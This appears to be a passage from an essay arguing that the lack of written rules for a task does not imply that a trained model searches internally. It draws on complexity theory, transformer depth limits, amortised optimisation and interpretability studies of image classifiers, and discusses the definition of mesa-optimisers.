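There are a few tasks for which one can prove something close to this. Suppose that a host hides a prize at random behind one of N doors, and a solver can only ask whether it is behind a particular door. If the solver tries a new door each time, it is equally likely to find the prize on any question from the first to the Nth. On average it therefore needs

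(1 + 2 + ... + N)/N = (N + 1)/2

questions, or 500.5 if there are 1,000 doors. (It can save a tiny fraction of a question on average by not asking about the last door.) Trying the doors in a cleverer order doesn't help, since a "no" reveals nothing about which of the remaining doors hides the prize. A solver that asks *k* questions and then guesses, if it has not found the prize, succeeds with probability (*k* + 1)/N. With 1,000 doors, 99 questions give it a 10% chance.

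This bound applies to every possible program on an ordinary computer. (A quantum computer that could ask about many doors at once would need a number of questions proportional to √N.) But the bound depends heavily on how little the solver can learn. If the host says after each question whether the prize is behind a higher-numbered or lower-numbered door, 10 questions are enough for 1,000 doors, because each answer can halve the possibilities. If the host always uses the same door, a solver can memorise it and ask nothing.

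In most tasks, the solver can also examine the problem itself. Someone who wants to factorise 91 can try dividing it by one number after another, but they can also use what they know about arithmetic. Mathematicians have used the structure of numbers to factorise large ones far faster than trial division could. Nobody has proved that factorising has no fast direct method, and the same is true of many other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast method at all (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but even a proof of this would not show that every slow method compares candidates.

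A large number of questions also does not always imply *internal* search. A robot that opens drawers until it finds a spoon is trying candidates in the world, but the program that controls it might contain only the rule "open the next drawer". A bound on the number of questions supports a claim about internal search only if both the questions and their answers have to be computed inside the model.

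### Counting steps in a row

A different kind of bound concerns how many steps a computation must carry out one after another. It matters for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer produces each token (a word or part of a word) in a forward pass, a single trip through a fixed stack of layers. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that information can only move up the stack during a forward pass, which puts "a hard cap on the number of serial steps".

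In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of constant depth can do anything a transformer does in one forward pass, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the number of digits it uses for each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Constant depth means that the longest chain of components stays the same length however long the input is. The circuit may still be wide, and its components can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Computer scientists strongly suspect, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot do some quite simple serial tasks.

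One of these tasks is a version of the shell game. Someone puts a ball under one of five cups and reads out a list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5", and the task is to say where the ball ends up. The obvious method is to follow the ball through every swap, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. If the suspicion about circuits is right, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

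The words "of every length" matter because a network with a few dozen layers might cope with any list it is likely to receive. One can also work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later proved that transformers can handle all tasks of this kind if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Nothing guarantees, however, that training would find the pairing method.

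Some limits have been proved without relying on conjectures. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu studied tasks that apply several functions in a row, each using the previous one's result. They proved that a language-model transformer with a given number of layers can apply the same number of functions only if its width grows as some power of the input's length.

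Models can get around these limits by writing down intermediate steps. After each forward pass, the model adds a token to its text, and the next pass can read it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed, under slightly idealised assumptions, that the gain depends on how many tokens the model can write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can follow the ball through a list of any length. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements,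 and found that written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

None of this shows that a task requires search. A solver that follows the ball keeps track of one position, and each swap determines the next. It never considers two possible positions or scores anything. The task may need many steps in a row, but the solver calculates each one directly.

Search does not always require many serial steps. A wide enough network could evaluate a thousand candidates in parallel and then compare their scores. So limiting the number of serial steps is different from limiting the number of candidates.

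A fixed stack of layers makes some kinds of search harder because, as *Searching for Search* points out, a layer cannot pass information back to itself. A search that uses its evaluation of one candidate to choose and evaluate the next would need another copy of the evaluation procedure in later layers, and training would have to learn each copy independently. Writing tokens removes this obstacle, because the same layers run again for each new token. But written working could be column addition or a comparison of rival answers, so its length doesn't show whether it involves search.

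### Doing the work in training or at run time

Even if someone has to search for good answers, the search need not happen when the model runs. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguished two ways of optimising. One is to work out the best answer to each problem as it arrives. If R(*x*, *y*) measures how good answer *y* is for problem *x*, the system computes

*y*\*(*x*) = the *y* that maximises R(*x*, *y*)

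afresh for every *x*. Millidge calls this direct optimisation. The name is easy to confuse with a direct policy, which does no such work when it runs, so "run-time optimisation" is clearer.

Amortised optimisation instead fits a function *f*<sub>θ</sub> to problems with known good answers, as training on human labels does. The system then answers a new problem *x* by computing *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) once. The method is called amortised because the large initial computation is spread over many uses. If run-time optimisation takes an hour per problem, and a network takes 1,000 hours to train and then a second per problem, the network saves time overall after just over 1,000 problems.

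The good answers may come from people or from search. Developers can run a slow search program on many problems and train a network to give the same answers, as they have done with some chess networks. Chess programs also use tables that other programs have built by search, before the game, for every position with seven or fewer pieces. These tables usually store the result of each position with best play, so a program still compares the results of its legal moves but doesn't have to look further ahead.

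Neither approach is better for everything. A run-time optimiser can use extra time to look at more possibilities, and a chess program of this kind needs only the rules and enough computing power. Millidge estimated that an amortised player would have to see millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions would depend on how well it generalised from them. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, used trained networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a search to choose between moves. People also seem to combine them, since they act mostly out of habit on familiar tasks but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy to concentrate.

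Nearly all machine learning uses amortised optimisation in the sense that training fits a function to examples, but that function isn't necessarily a direct policy. Millidge noted that, for some problems, the best way to produce the right answers might be for the network to optimise internally at run time, making it a mesa-optimiser. He was unsure how likely this was, but thought the fixed length of a forward pass made it difficult for a powerful mesa-optimiser to form within one. He thought one might form across several passes, with earlier outputs carrying information to later ones.

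Whether stored answers can replace search depends on how much new problems have in common with old ones. Suppose a company stores customers' four-digit PINs after scrambling them with a hash function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. Someone who wants to recover a PIN can scramble each of the 10,000 possibilities until one matches, which takes about 5,000 attempts on average. Or they can scramble all 10,000 once, store the results in a table and look up every later PIN immediately.

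Security engineers prevent this by adding a random string, or salt, to each PIN before scrambling it. A 64-bit salt has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, so a complete table would need about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> rows. Work on one customer's PIN then doesn't help with the next customer's, and the only known way to recover a PIN is to try possibilities again for each salt.

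## Why neither property implies the other

Recovering a salted PIN takes one sentence to describe but, as far as anyone knows, thousands of attempts to do. Other tasks take a million bits to describe but only one step to do. A task's description length can therefore be high while its running time is low, or the reverse.

Neither property implies the other because the shortest program for a task is usually not the fastest. A task's description length is the length of the shortest program that gives all the right answers, however slow, and its running time is that of the fastest such program, however long. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a program that plays out every continuation is short but slow, while a table of the best move in every position is longer but answers at once.

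Neither the length of a program's description nor the amount of computation it does determines whether it compares candidates. A program can spend a long time on a single calculation or check three options quickly. Inferring internal search from missing rules therefore assumes both that a long description implies a lot of computation and that a lot of computation implies search, and neither is guaranteed.

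### Marr's three levels

Marr's later distinction between three levels of analysis helps to locate the problem. The top level is what a system computes and why, the middle level is the algorithm and the way it represents its inputs and outputs, and the bottom level is the hardware. In *Vision* (1982), he illustrated them with a cash register. At the top level, it adds up prices. At the middle level, it may add digits from right to left and carry, as a child does on paper. At the bottom level, the register uses wires and transistors, while the child uses neurons. Marr thought the levels constrain each other only loosely, since many algorithms can compute the same thing and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm.

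A specification belongs to the top level, and internal search belongs to the middle level. If nobody can write down what makes a ruling good, the top-level account is incomplete, but the choice of algorithm remains open. If lawyers cannot state their *method*, the gap is at the middle level, but it concerns only the algorithm lawyers use, and a trained model may use a different one.

### A long description and a quick answer

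The random yes-or-no table for 20-bit strings has 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photographs. A program can use each string as a row number, so it can find any answer with one lookup.

Search would not help here, because the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and the only way to tell which is right is to consult the table.

"One lookup" assumes a computer that can jump straight to any place in its memory, which a circuit can't do. The simplest circuit for the table uses each bit of the question to discard half of the remaining rows, which takes 1,048,575 switches arranged in 20 layers. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every parameter takes part in every forward pass, so a network that had memorised the table would also do a great deal of arithmetic for each answer. For such circuits and networks, a long description does imply a lot of computation,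 but it still doesn't imply search, because the computation only retrieves a stored answer.

### A short description and a long computation

Subset-sum is the reverse case, a task that is easy to specify but requires search. The task is to say whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. A list of 60 numbers has 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup>, subsets. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

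A better method, called meet-in-the-middle, splits the list into two halves of 30 numbers. Each half has 2<sup>30</sup> subsets, about a billion, and the program makes a sorted list of the sums for each half. It then looks for one sum from each list that together make the target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 11 and the target is 13. The first two numbers have the sums 0, 3, 8 and 11, and the last two have 0, 5, 11 and 16. The program starts with the smallest sum on the left and the largest on the right:

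- 0 + 16 = 16 is too big, so it moves down the right-hand list.
- 0 + 11 = 11 is too small, so it moves up the left-hand list.
- 3 + 11 = 14 is too big.
- 3 + 5 = 8 is too small.
- 8 + 5 = 13 is the target.

The program had to check only 5 of the 16 possible pairs, because each failure ruled out others. For 60 numbers, the method takes on the order of 10<sup>9</sup> steps instead of 10<sup>18</sup>. It is still a search, because the program repeatedly forms candidates and compares them with the target.

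Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published this method in 1974. In 2025, *Beating Meet-in-the-Middle for Subset Balancing Problems* still listed as a major open question whether any method could reduce the exponent below *n*/2 for every list of *n* numbers. Li and Ye (2026) reduced it to about 0.499998*n* in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, and noted that OpenAI had independently released a method with an exponent of 0.49*n*. For 60 numbers, Li and Ye's reduction would save about 0.01 per cent of the steps, even with no overheads. Their method still looks for two partial solutions that fit together, although one part of it counts compatible pairs in bulk instead of testing each one.

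Computer scientists have not proved that subset-sum is hard, so a much better method might turn up, and the example depends on the present state of knowledge. But some tasks have short descriptions and provably long running times. One is to decide whether a given program stops within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps on a given input, where *n* is the combined length of the program and the input. By the time hierarchy theorem, any program that answers this question for all lengths must take exponentially long on some inputs. The obvious method is to run the given program and count the steps, which involves no candidates. So even a proof that a task needs a vast amount of computation would not show that it needs search.

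### Similar descriptions and different amounts of work

The length of a description doesn't determine the amount of work, because tasks with nearly the same description can need very different amounts. Satisfiability problems are an example. Each consists of a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false, such as "*x* or *y*", and the task is to say whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The specifications of 2-SAT and 3-SAT differ by one word, since each clause has two items in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT.

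A 2-SAT clause is useful because ruling out one item forces the other. Suppose the clauses are "*x* or *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *y* or *z*". If *y* were false, the first clause would force *x* to be true and the second would force it to be false. So *y* must be true, and the third clause then forces *z* to be true. A program can follow all such chains in time proportional to the length of the formula. The formula has no solution exactly when some variable's being true would force it to be false and its being false would force it to be true. (A program could also guess a value and switch if it met a contradiction. That would be search, although a cheap one.)

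In 3-SAT, ruling out one item leaves a choice between two others, so the chains branch. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means its solutions are quick to check and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, late November 2026) still described as unsolved.

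Computer scientists had also generally accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that the new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, and that OpenAI had checked the proof by machine but outside specialists had not yet reviewed it. Anthropic's Claude produced a second claimed refutation. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) accept that the hypothesis is false but consider a weaker one still plausible, which rules out any algorithm that takes about 2<sup>*n*<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> steps for a constant ε above zero. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026)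 says only that the preprints "claim to refute" the original hypothesis.

If the refutations hold, computer scientists were wrong for decades about how much work 3-SAT takes, even though its specification was perfectly clear. They could not determine the running time from the specification.

The determinant and the permanent are a similar pair from algebra. For a square of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger squares, both add up one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A square with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. Because of the minus signs, a program can find the determinant by elimination in a few thousand multiplications. Elimination doesn't work for the permanent,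 and the standard method takes roughly 20 million steps, about doubling with each extra row.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published separate proofs that the gap is fundamental, though there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Whatever a review finds, neither calculation involves comparing candidates, and the permanent is just a very long sum.

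### A game with a direct rule

Games seem to require search because each move allows replies, which allow further moves. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, there are 12 possible first moves, and a program could explore the consequences of each.

Charles Bouton published a rule in 1901 that makes this unnecessary. Write the piles in binary and combine them with XOR, which puts a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s:

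| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pile of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pile of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR of 3, 4 and 5 is 2. The player then finds a pile that has a 1 in the same binary column as the leading 1 of this result. Here that is the pile of 3, which the player reduces to 3 XOR 2 = 1. The piles are now 1, 4 and 5, and their XOR is 0.

This wins because any move from a position with an XOR of 0 changes exactly one pile, which makes the XOR nonzero. The player following the rule can then return it to 0. The opponent therefore always faces an XOR of 0 and eventually has no objects left to take.

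Nim with 20 piles of up to 1,000 objects has about 10<sup>60</sup> positions, but applying the rule still takes only a couple of passes through the piles. Before 1901, an expert who had never found the rule might reasonably have concluded that good play required looking ahead, even though it didn't.

Some games have no such rule, as far as anyone knows. A participant in the forum discussion of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers proposed one in which players take turns to add "A" or "B" to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after every move. The first player wins if, after ten moves, the string starts with a 1 in binary. From a random starting string, a program can play out all 1,024 continuations, but nobody knows a direct way to pick the right move. The rules are about as short as Nim's, apart from the hash function, which is itself a short program.

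### The four combinations

A task with both a long description and a long computation is easy to build. Suppose the solver receives a 20-bit string and a 3-SAT formula, and the right answer is the string's entry in a fixed table of random bits, flipped if the formula has a solution. Describing the task takes about as many bits as the table contains. Anyone who had the table and could do the task quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, by checking whether the answer differed from the table's entry.

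| | Little computation | A lot of computation, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Nim, 2-SAT and the determinant, which all have direct methods | Subset-sum and 3-SAT, where practical methods search, and the permanent, where they add up terms |
| Long description | A random yes-or-no table, where the method is a lookup | The random table combined with 3-SAT |

### Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

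When computer scientists call 3-SAT hard, they mean that no known method is fast on *every* formula. A model only has to do well on the cases it is given, which may be much easier. The MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams said in an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that satisfiability is "solved all the time in practice" and is extremely useful for verification.

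Some subset-sum problems can be solved without search. Suppose each number on the list is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30, and the target is 40. A solver can start with the largest number and take each one that still fits. It takes 30, which leaves 10, skips 14, takes 7, which leaves 3, and takes 3. It never has to undo a choice, because if it skipped a number that fitted, the smaller ones would add up to too little. A list of 60 such numbers takes at most 60 comparisons, although it has 2^60 subsets, as many as any other list of 60.

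Random lists fall in between. According to *Beating Meet-in-the-Middle for Subset Balancing Problems*, researchers reduced the exponent for average cases to 0.337*n* in 2010 and later to 0.283*n*. For 60 numbers, ignoring overheads, these exponents give about 1.2 million and 130,000 steps, compared with a billion for meet-in-the-middle. The hardest random 3-SAT formulas have around 4.27 clauses per variable. Formulas with far fewer clauses usually have so many solutions that a program soon finds one.

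Easier cases can still require search. Practical satisfiability programs search by guessing values, following the consequences and learning from contradictions, but they need remarkably few guesses on many real formulas. Some tasks are hard in nearly every case, including the salted PIN, which security engineers designed to be that way.

Theoretical progress can be just as far from practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of the new 3-SAT methods gives no speedup below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

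This matters for legal rulings because someone could probably prove that they are hard in the worst case. A lawyer could draft a contract whose obligations encode a 3-SAT formula, so that deciding whether the parties can meet all of them is NP-complete. But courts are unlikely to receive such a contract, and a model could decide real disputes well without being able to handle one. We would therefore learn very little from the proof about the computation needed for ordinary rulings.

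### Premises that would connect the two

A defender of the inference can accept all of these examples but reply that they are artificial, and that the tasks people care about may usually need search when they have no written rules. That claim is more sensible, but it needs a reason to support it.

One possible reason is that tasks people cannot codify usually also have many novel cases. No table could cover every dispute or plot, so a model has to work something out for each new one. This supports search only if the new cases differ from the old ones in ways that a direct policy cannot handle, and comparing candidates helps with those differences. Novelty alone is not enough. Almost all of the roughly 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of 20-digit numbers are new to the person who adds them, but column addition still works. People also recognise friends in photographs they have never seen.

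The lack of a written direct method is evidence that none exists only if people have looked hard for one and can state the methods they use. For problems that many mathematicians have attacked, a defender could therefore argue with some plausibility that people would have found and written down a direct method if there were one. Fifty years of work on subset-sum produced better searches but no fast direct method for the general case, which is decent evidence that there isn't one. The argument fails for tacit skills, which are a large share of what people cannot codify, because people cannot state how they perform them. For example, a cyclist may balance by a direct method without being able to explain it.

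The defender's best option may be to appeal to how experts work. Judges consider rival rulings before choosing one, and novelists write and discard drafts, so both appear to generate candidates and evaluate them. This is at least evidence about an algorithm, but it extends to a trained model only if three conditions hold. The experts' comparisons must produce their decisions rather than justify decisions already made. Good work must require such comparisons, even for a system whose memory and practice differ from a person's. And the model must be unable to learn the results directly from millions of finished rulings and novels.

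Suppose that one of these premises is true. It would still make the link between missing rules and search an empirical correlation, which is much weaker than an entailment. Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Say that 80 per cent of the tasks people cannot codify have many novel cases, compared with 40 per cent of the tasks they can. Say also that half of all tasks with many novel cases need search, compared with a tenth of the rest, whether or not people can codify them. Then the chance that a task needs search is

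0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 per cent

if people cannot codify it, and

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 per cent

if they can. Learning that a task has no written rules should make someone somewhat more inclined to expect search, but on these numbers most such tasks still would not need it.

With the same numbers, once someone knows that a task has many novel cases, the chance is 50 per cent whether or not anyone can write the rules. The lack of rules was useful only as evidence of novelty, so it adds nothing for anyone who can examine the cases directly.

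## Perceptual recognition as a counterexample

Suppose someone tries to write rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a cat. A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The rule "it has pointed ears and whiskers" is useless until someone defines ears and whiskers in terms of those numbers, and a cat asleep with its back to the camera may show neither. People's knowledge of how to recognise cats is tacit. Neural networks nevertheless label such photographs well, and the standard ones do so in one fixed pass through their layers.

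The inference from missing rules to internal search is meant to hold for every task, so a single exception would refute it. Recognising cats is an exception if both of these claims are true:

- Nobody can write compact rules for recognising cats in photographs.
- At least one network recognises cats in photographs well without searching internally.

Few people would dispute the first claim. The second needs evidence, because a network could in principle compare many candidates in parallel during one pass, but writers on mesa-optimisers usually take it for granted. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), for example, describes a classifier that processes some features of an image, returns "dog" or "cat" and "is not an optimizer". The best evidence for the second claim comes from researchers who have worked out what some of the layers compute.

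### From edges to objects

Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. A convolutional network has layers of simple units, each of which covers a small region of the layer below. A unit multiplies each value in its region by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a unit that covers two columns of three pixels, with weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. If the left-hand pixels have a brightness of 200 and the right-hand ones 50, the total is 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450. If all six pixels are equally bright, as on a blank wall, the total is 0.

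*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how later units build on such edges in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet benchmark. Its early layers combine edges into lines and short curves. A unit for a longer curve has positive weights for short curves whose position and direction would make them part of it, and negative weights for short curves in the opposite direction. In higher layers, some units respond to dog heads that face left and others to dog heads that face right. The two groups inhibit each other, and later units respond to either. A car unit responds to wheels in the lower part of its region and windows in the upper part. Finally, the network scores each category with a weighted sum of its final features and outputs the highest-scoring one.

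Each unit only adds up signals from the layer below. No step below the top produces "cat" as a possible answer and checks it against the picture.

Olah and colleagues understood the curve units well enough to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and their version behaved much like the learned one. So people can sometimes write down part of a method after a network has learned it. Other parts were messier. One unit responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the next layer spread the car signal over units that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers had also studied only a small part of one network, so it's unclear how the rest works.

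### Adding up evidence from small patches

A network whose design leaves little room for search is better evidence. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one called BagNet. They changed a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, so that each of its final features depends on only one small square of the image. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each of these patches, uses them to work out how strongly the patch supports each category, and averages the results:

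*s<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*P*) Σ *w<sub>c</sub>* · *h*(*x<sub>p</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>p</sub>* is one of *P* patches, *h*(*x<sub>p</sub>*) is the list of its features, *w<sub>c</sub>* is a list of weights for category *c*, and *s<sub>c</sub>* is the category's score. If an image had only four patches, with evidence for "cat" of 6, 5, 0 and −1 and for "dog" of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the scores would be 2.5 and 1.5, and BagNet would label the image "cat". An average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so BagNet ignores how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a real bicycle would.

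ImageNet results often count an answer as right if the correct category is among the five the network scores highest. By this measure, BagNet was right 87.6 per cent of the time with patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2 per cent of the image. With patches 17 pixels wide it was right 80.5 per cent of the time, roughly as often as AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. The best systems of this kind before deep learning had reached about 75 per cent.

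BagNet cannot compare interpretations of the whole image, because it combines the patches only by averaging them. It could still search within a single patch, since each patch goes through many layers.

The image patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for a class also suggest why nobody had managed to write the rules. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to hold up their catch for the camera. A programmer would be unlikely to think of that clue, and would need many more like it.

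Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks worked similarly. They scrambled photographs into textures that kept local details but lost the overall shapes, which made many of them much harder for people to recognise. The accuracy of VGG-16, a popular network at the time, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. But deeper networks combined distant parts of an image more, so a simple sum of patches described them less well.

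### What newer networks do

Around the same time, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks mostly classified the images by texture and people by shape, and many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the images favoured texture, partly because it filled the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its normal accuracy. Cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares, which breaks up local shapes, left it with 28 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained by more modern methods kept 62 per cent after the shuffling, and people, who saw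 each image for 200 milliseconds, kept 76 per cent.

BagNet shows how well a network can classify images by adding up local clues, but it isn't a good model of how newer networks do it.

Many current systems are vision transformers. A common version cuts an image into 196 patches, and in each of its 12 layers every patch can draw on information from all the others. The number of layers is still fixed, and an image goes through them once. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) follows a photograph of a Granny Smith apple through such a network. In the first six layers, the most important features responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared next, followed by features for round fruit, and then a feature that combined colour with shape and responded only to Granny Smiths. The study also examined about 6,600 features from three transformers and found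 the same general progression, from colours and lines to objects and their parts.

Researchers can check that such a circuit matters by disabling parts of it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, fixed the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet categories at their average values. The accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, fell from 60 to 22 per cent, while fixing random features did not lower it. In another network, DINO, accuracy fell only from 76 to 62 per cent, so much of its recognition depended on other features. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, studied connections instead of features. They compared each photograph with a copy in which a plausible background replaced the object. A transformer could still recognise a given class using only a small fraction of its connections. *Metonymic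 Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a related method to trace how a transformer recognises abstract concepts from concrete visual features.

In these circuits, features combine into more specific features, and no stage appears in which the network proposes a label and tests it. This doesn't prove that the networks have no such stage. The analysis of the Granny Smith, for instance, averages over all the patches and captures the exchange of information between them only indirectly, so it could miss a comparison made during that exchange. But anyone who thinks these networks search should be able to suggest which candidates they compare and in which layers.

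(Some AI assistants now write out their reasoning about a picture before answering, or zoom in on parts of it, and they may well be searching when they do. The counterexample needs only one system that manages without.)

### How quickly people recognise things

People recognise objects too quickly for their brains to be trying out a long series of possibilities. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard (1982) pointed out that neurons need a few milliseconds for each basic operation, while people carry out complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds. If an operation takes 5 milliseconds and recognising a face takes 500, there is time for only about 100 operations in a row, whereas AI programs of the day often needed millions.

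Later experiments left even less time. Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether they contained an animal. After about 150 milliseconds, electrical activity on the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals. At 10 milliseconds per step, that is enough time for about 15 steps. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that researchers can read an object's identity from the first responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

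How long someone sees an image is a less useful measurement. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, people and macaques can recognise objects accurately after seeing them for less than 100 milliseconds. But the brain keeps working after the image disappears. In the experiment described in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, information about an object's category emerged later when people saw the images more briefly.

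Feldman's limit applies only to sequential steps, so it does not rule out a search that tries thousands of objects in parallel. The speed of human vision therefore supports the same conclusion as the circuits, but less strongly.

### Whether picking the highest score is a search

A defender of the inference could say that these networks do search. An ImageNet classifier scores 1,000 labels and returns the highest-scoring one, which sounds like evaluating candidates and choosing the best.

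That description fits the last step, but that step is a tiny part of the computation. ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 scores from 2,048 features, which takes about 2 million multiplications out of roughly 4 billion for the whole pass, or 0.05 per cent. Nearly all the computation produces features that the labels share. The comparison is also unnecessary, since a network that only has to detect cats can compute a single score and answer "yes" if it is above zero.

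If choosing the highest score made a network a mesa-optimiser, the definition would exclude almost nothing. Take any procedure *f* that gives the answer *f*(*x*) to a question *x*, and define

R(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* = *f*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

The procedure always gives the answer with the highest R, so one could describe a lookup table, a thermostat or column addition as choosing the best of several options. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that one can say a bottle cap "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but nobody learns anything from that. Their definition avoids this problem by requiring a system to search using an objective represented inside it.

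A classifier's scores may not be such an objective. They seem different from the scores in a chess program, which can generate a move, work out where it leads and then judge the result. A classifier has no separate way to judge the label "cat". It has to run its whole recognition process to get the score for "cat", so it has already done the recognising before there are scores to compare.

Someone could still call the last step a search. Image classifiers would then no longer be a counterexample, but this would have nothing to do with missing rules, because every classifier that picks the highest score would count as searching, including one that tells black squares from white ones.

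### Perception as inference

Another objection is that seeing is a kind of inference, because many different scenes could produce the same image. A small cat nearby and a large one far away can cast the same shape on the eye. In the theory called analysis by synthesis, a perceiver guesses at a scene, generates the image it would produce, compares that with the actual image and revises the guess. A program that works this way searches. With 1,000 kinds of object, 100 poses and 10 kinds of lighting, it would have a million scenes to choose from.

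Bayes' rule says which scenes a perceiver should believe in. If *s* is a scene and *x* an image, then

p(*s* | *x*) = p(*x* | *s*) p(*s*) / p(*x*)

In words, a scene is more probable if it was likely to begin with and would probably have produced this image. But the rule doesn't say how to find the answer. One can also amortise the work, by doing it during training. Developers draw a large number of scenes at random, generate an image from each, and train a network to go back from the image to the scene. In symbols, they adjust the parameters φ of a network q to maximise the average of

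log q<sub>φ</sub>(*s* | *x*)

over these pairs. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, q<sub>φ</sub>(*s* | *x*) approaches p(*s* | *x*). The trained network then goes straight from a new image to probable scenes without generating any images for comparison. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (1995) developed this idea in *The Helmholtz Machine*, which pairs a network that generates data with a recognition network that infers the likely causes. An ordinary classifier takes a shorter route to a similar result, because people supply the labels and it never needs a model of how scenes produce images.

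So a network, when it runs, can give the answers that inference would give without doing analysis by synthesis. Sometimes the inference itself needs no search. Suppose half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs, and whiskers are visible in 80 per cent of the cats and 20 per cent of the dogs. If whiskers are visible, the probability of a cat is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent, which takes one line of arithmetic to calculate.

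In *Motivating mesa-optimization*, a post written for an introductory course on AI safety, Conmy counts Bayesian updating as optimisation because the updated beliefs are better than the earlier ones. This definition is much looser than the one Hubinger and colleagues use, and Conmy still expects optimisation to be more useful for choosing a sequence of actions than for a yes-or-no classifier.

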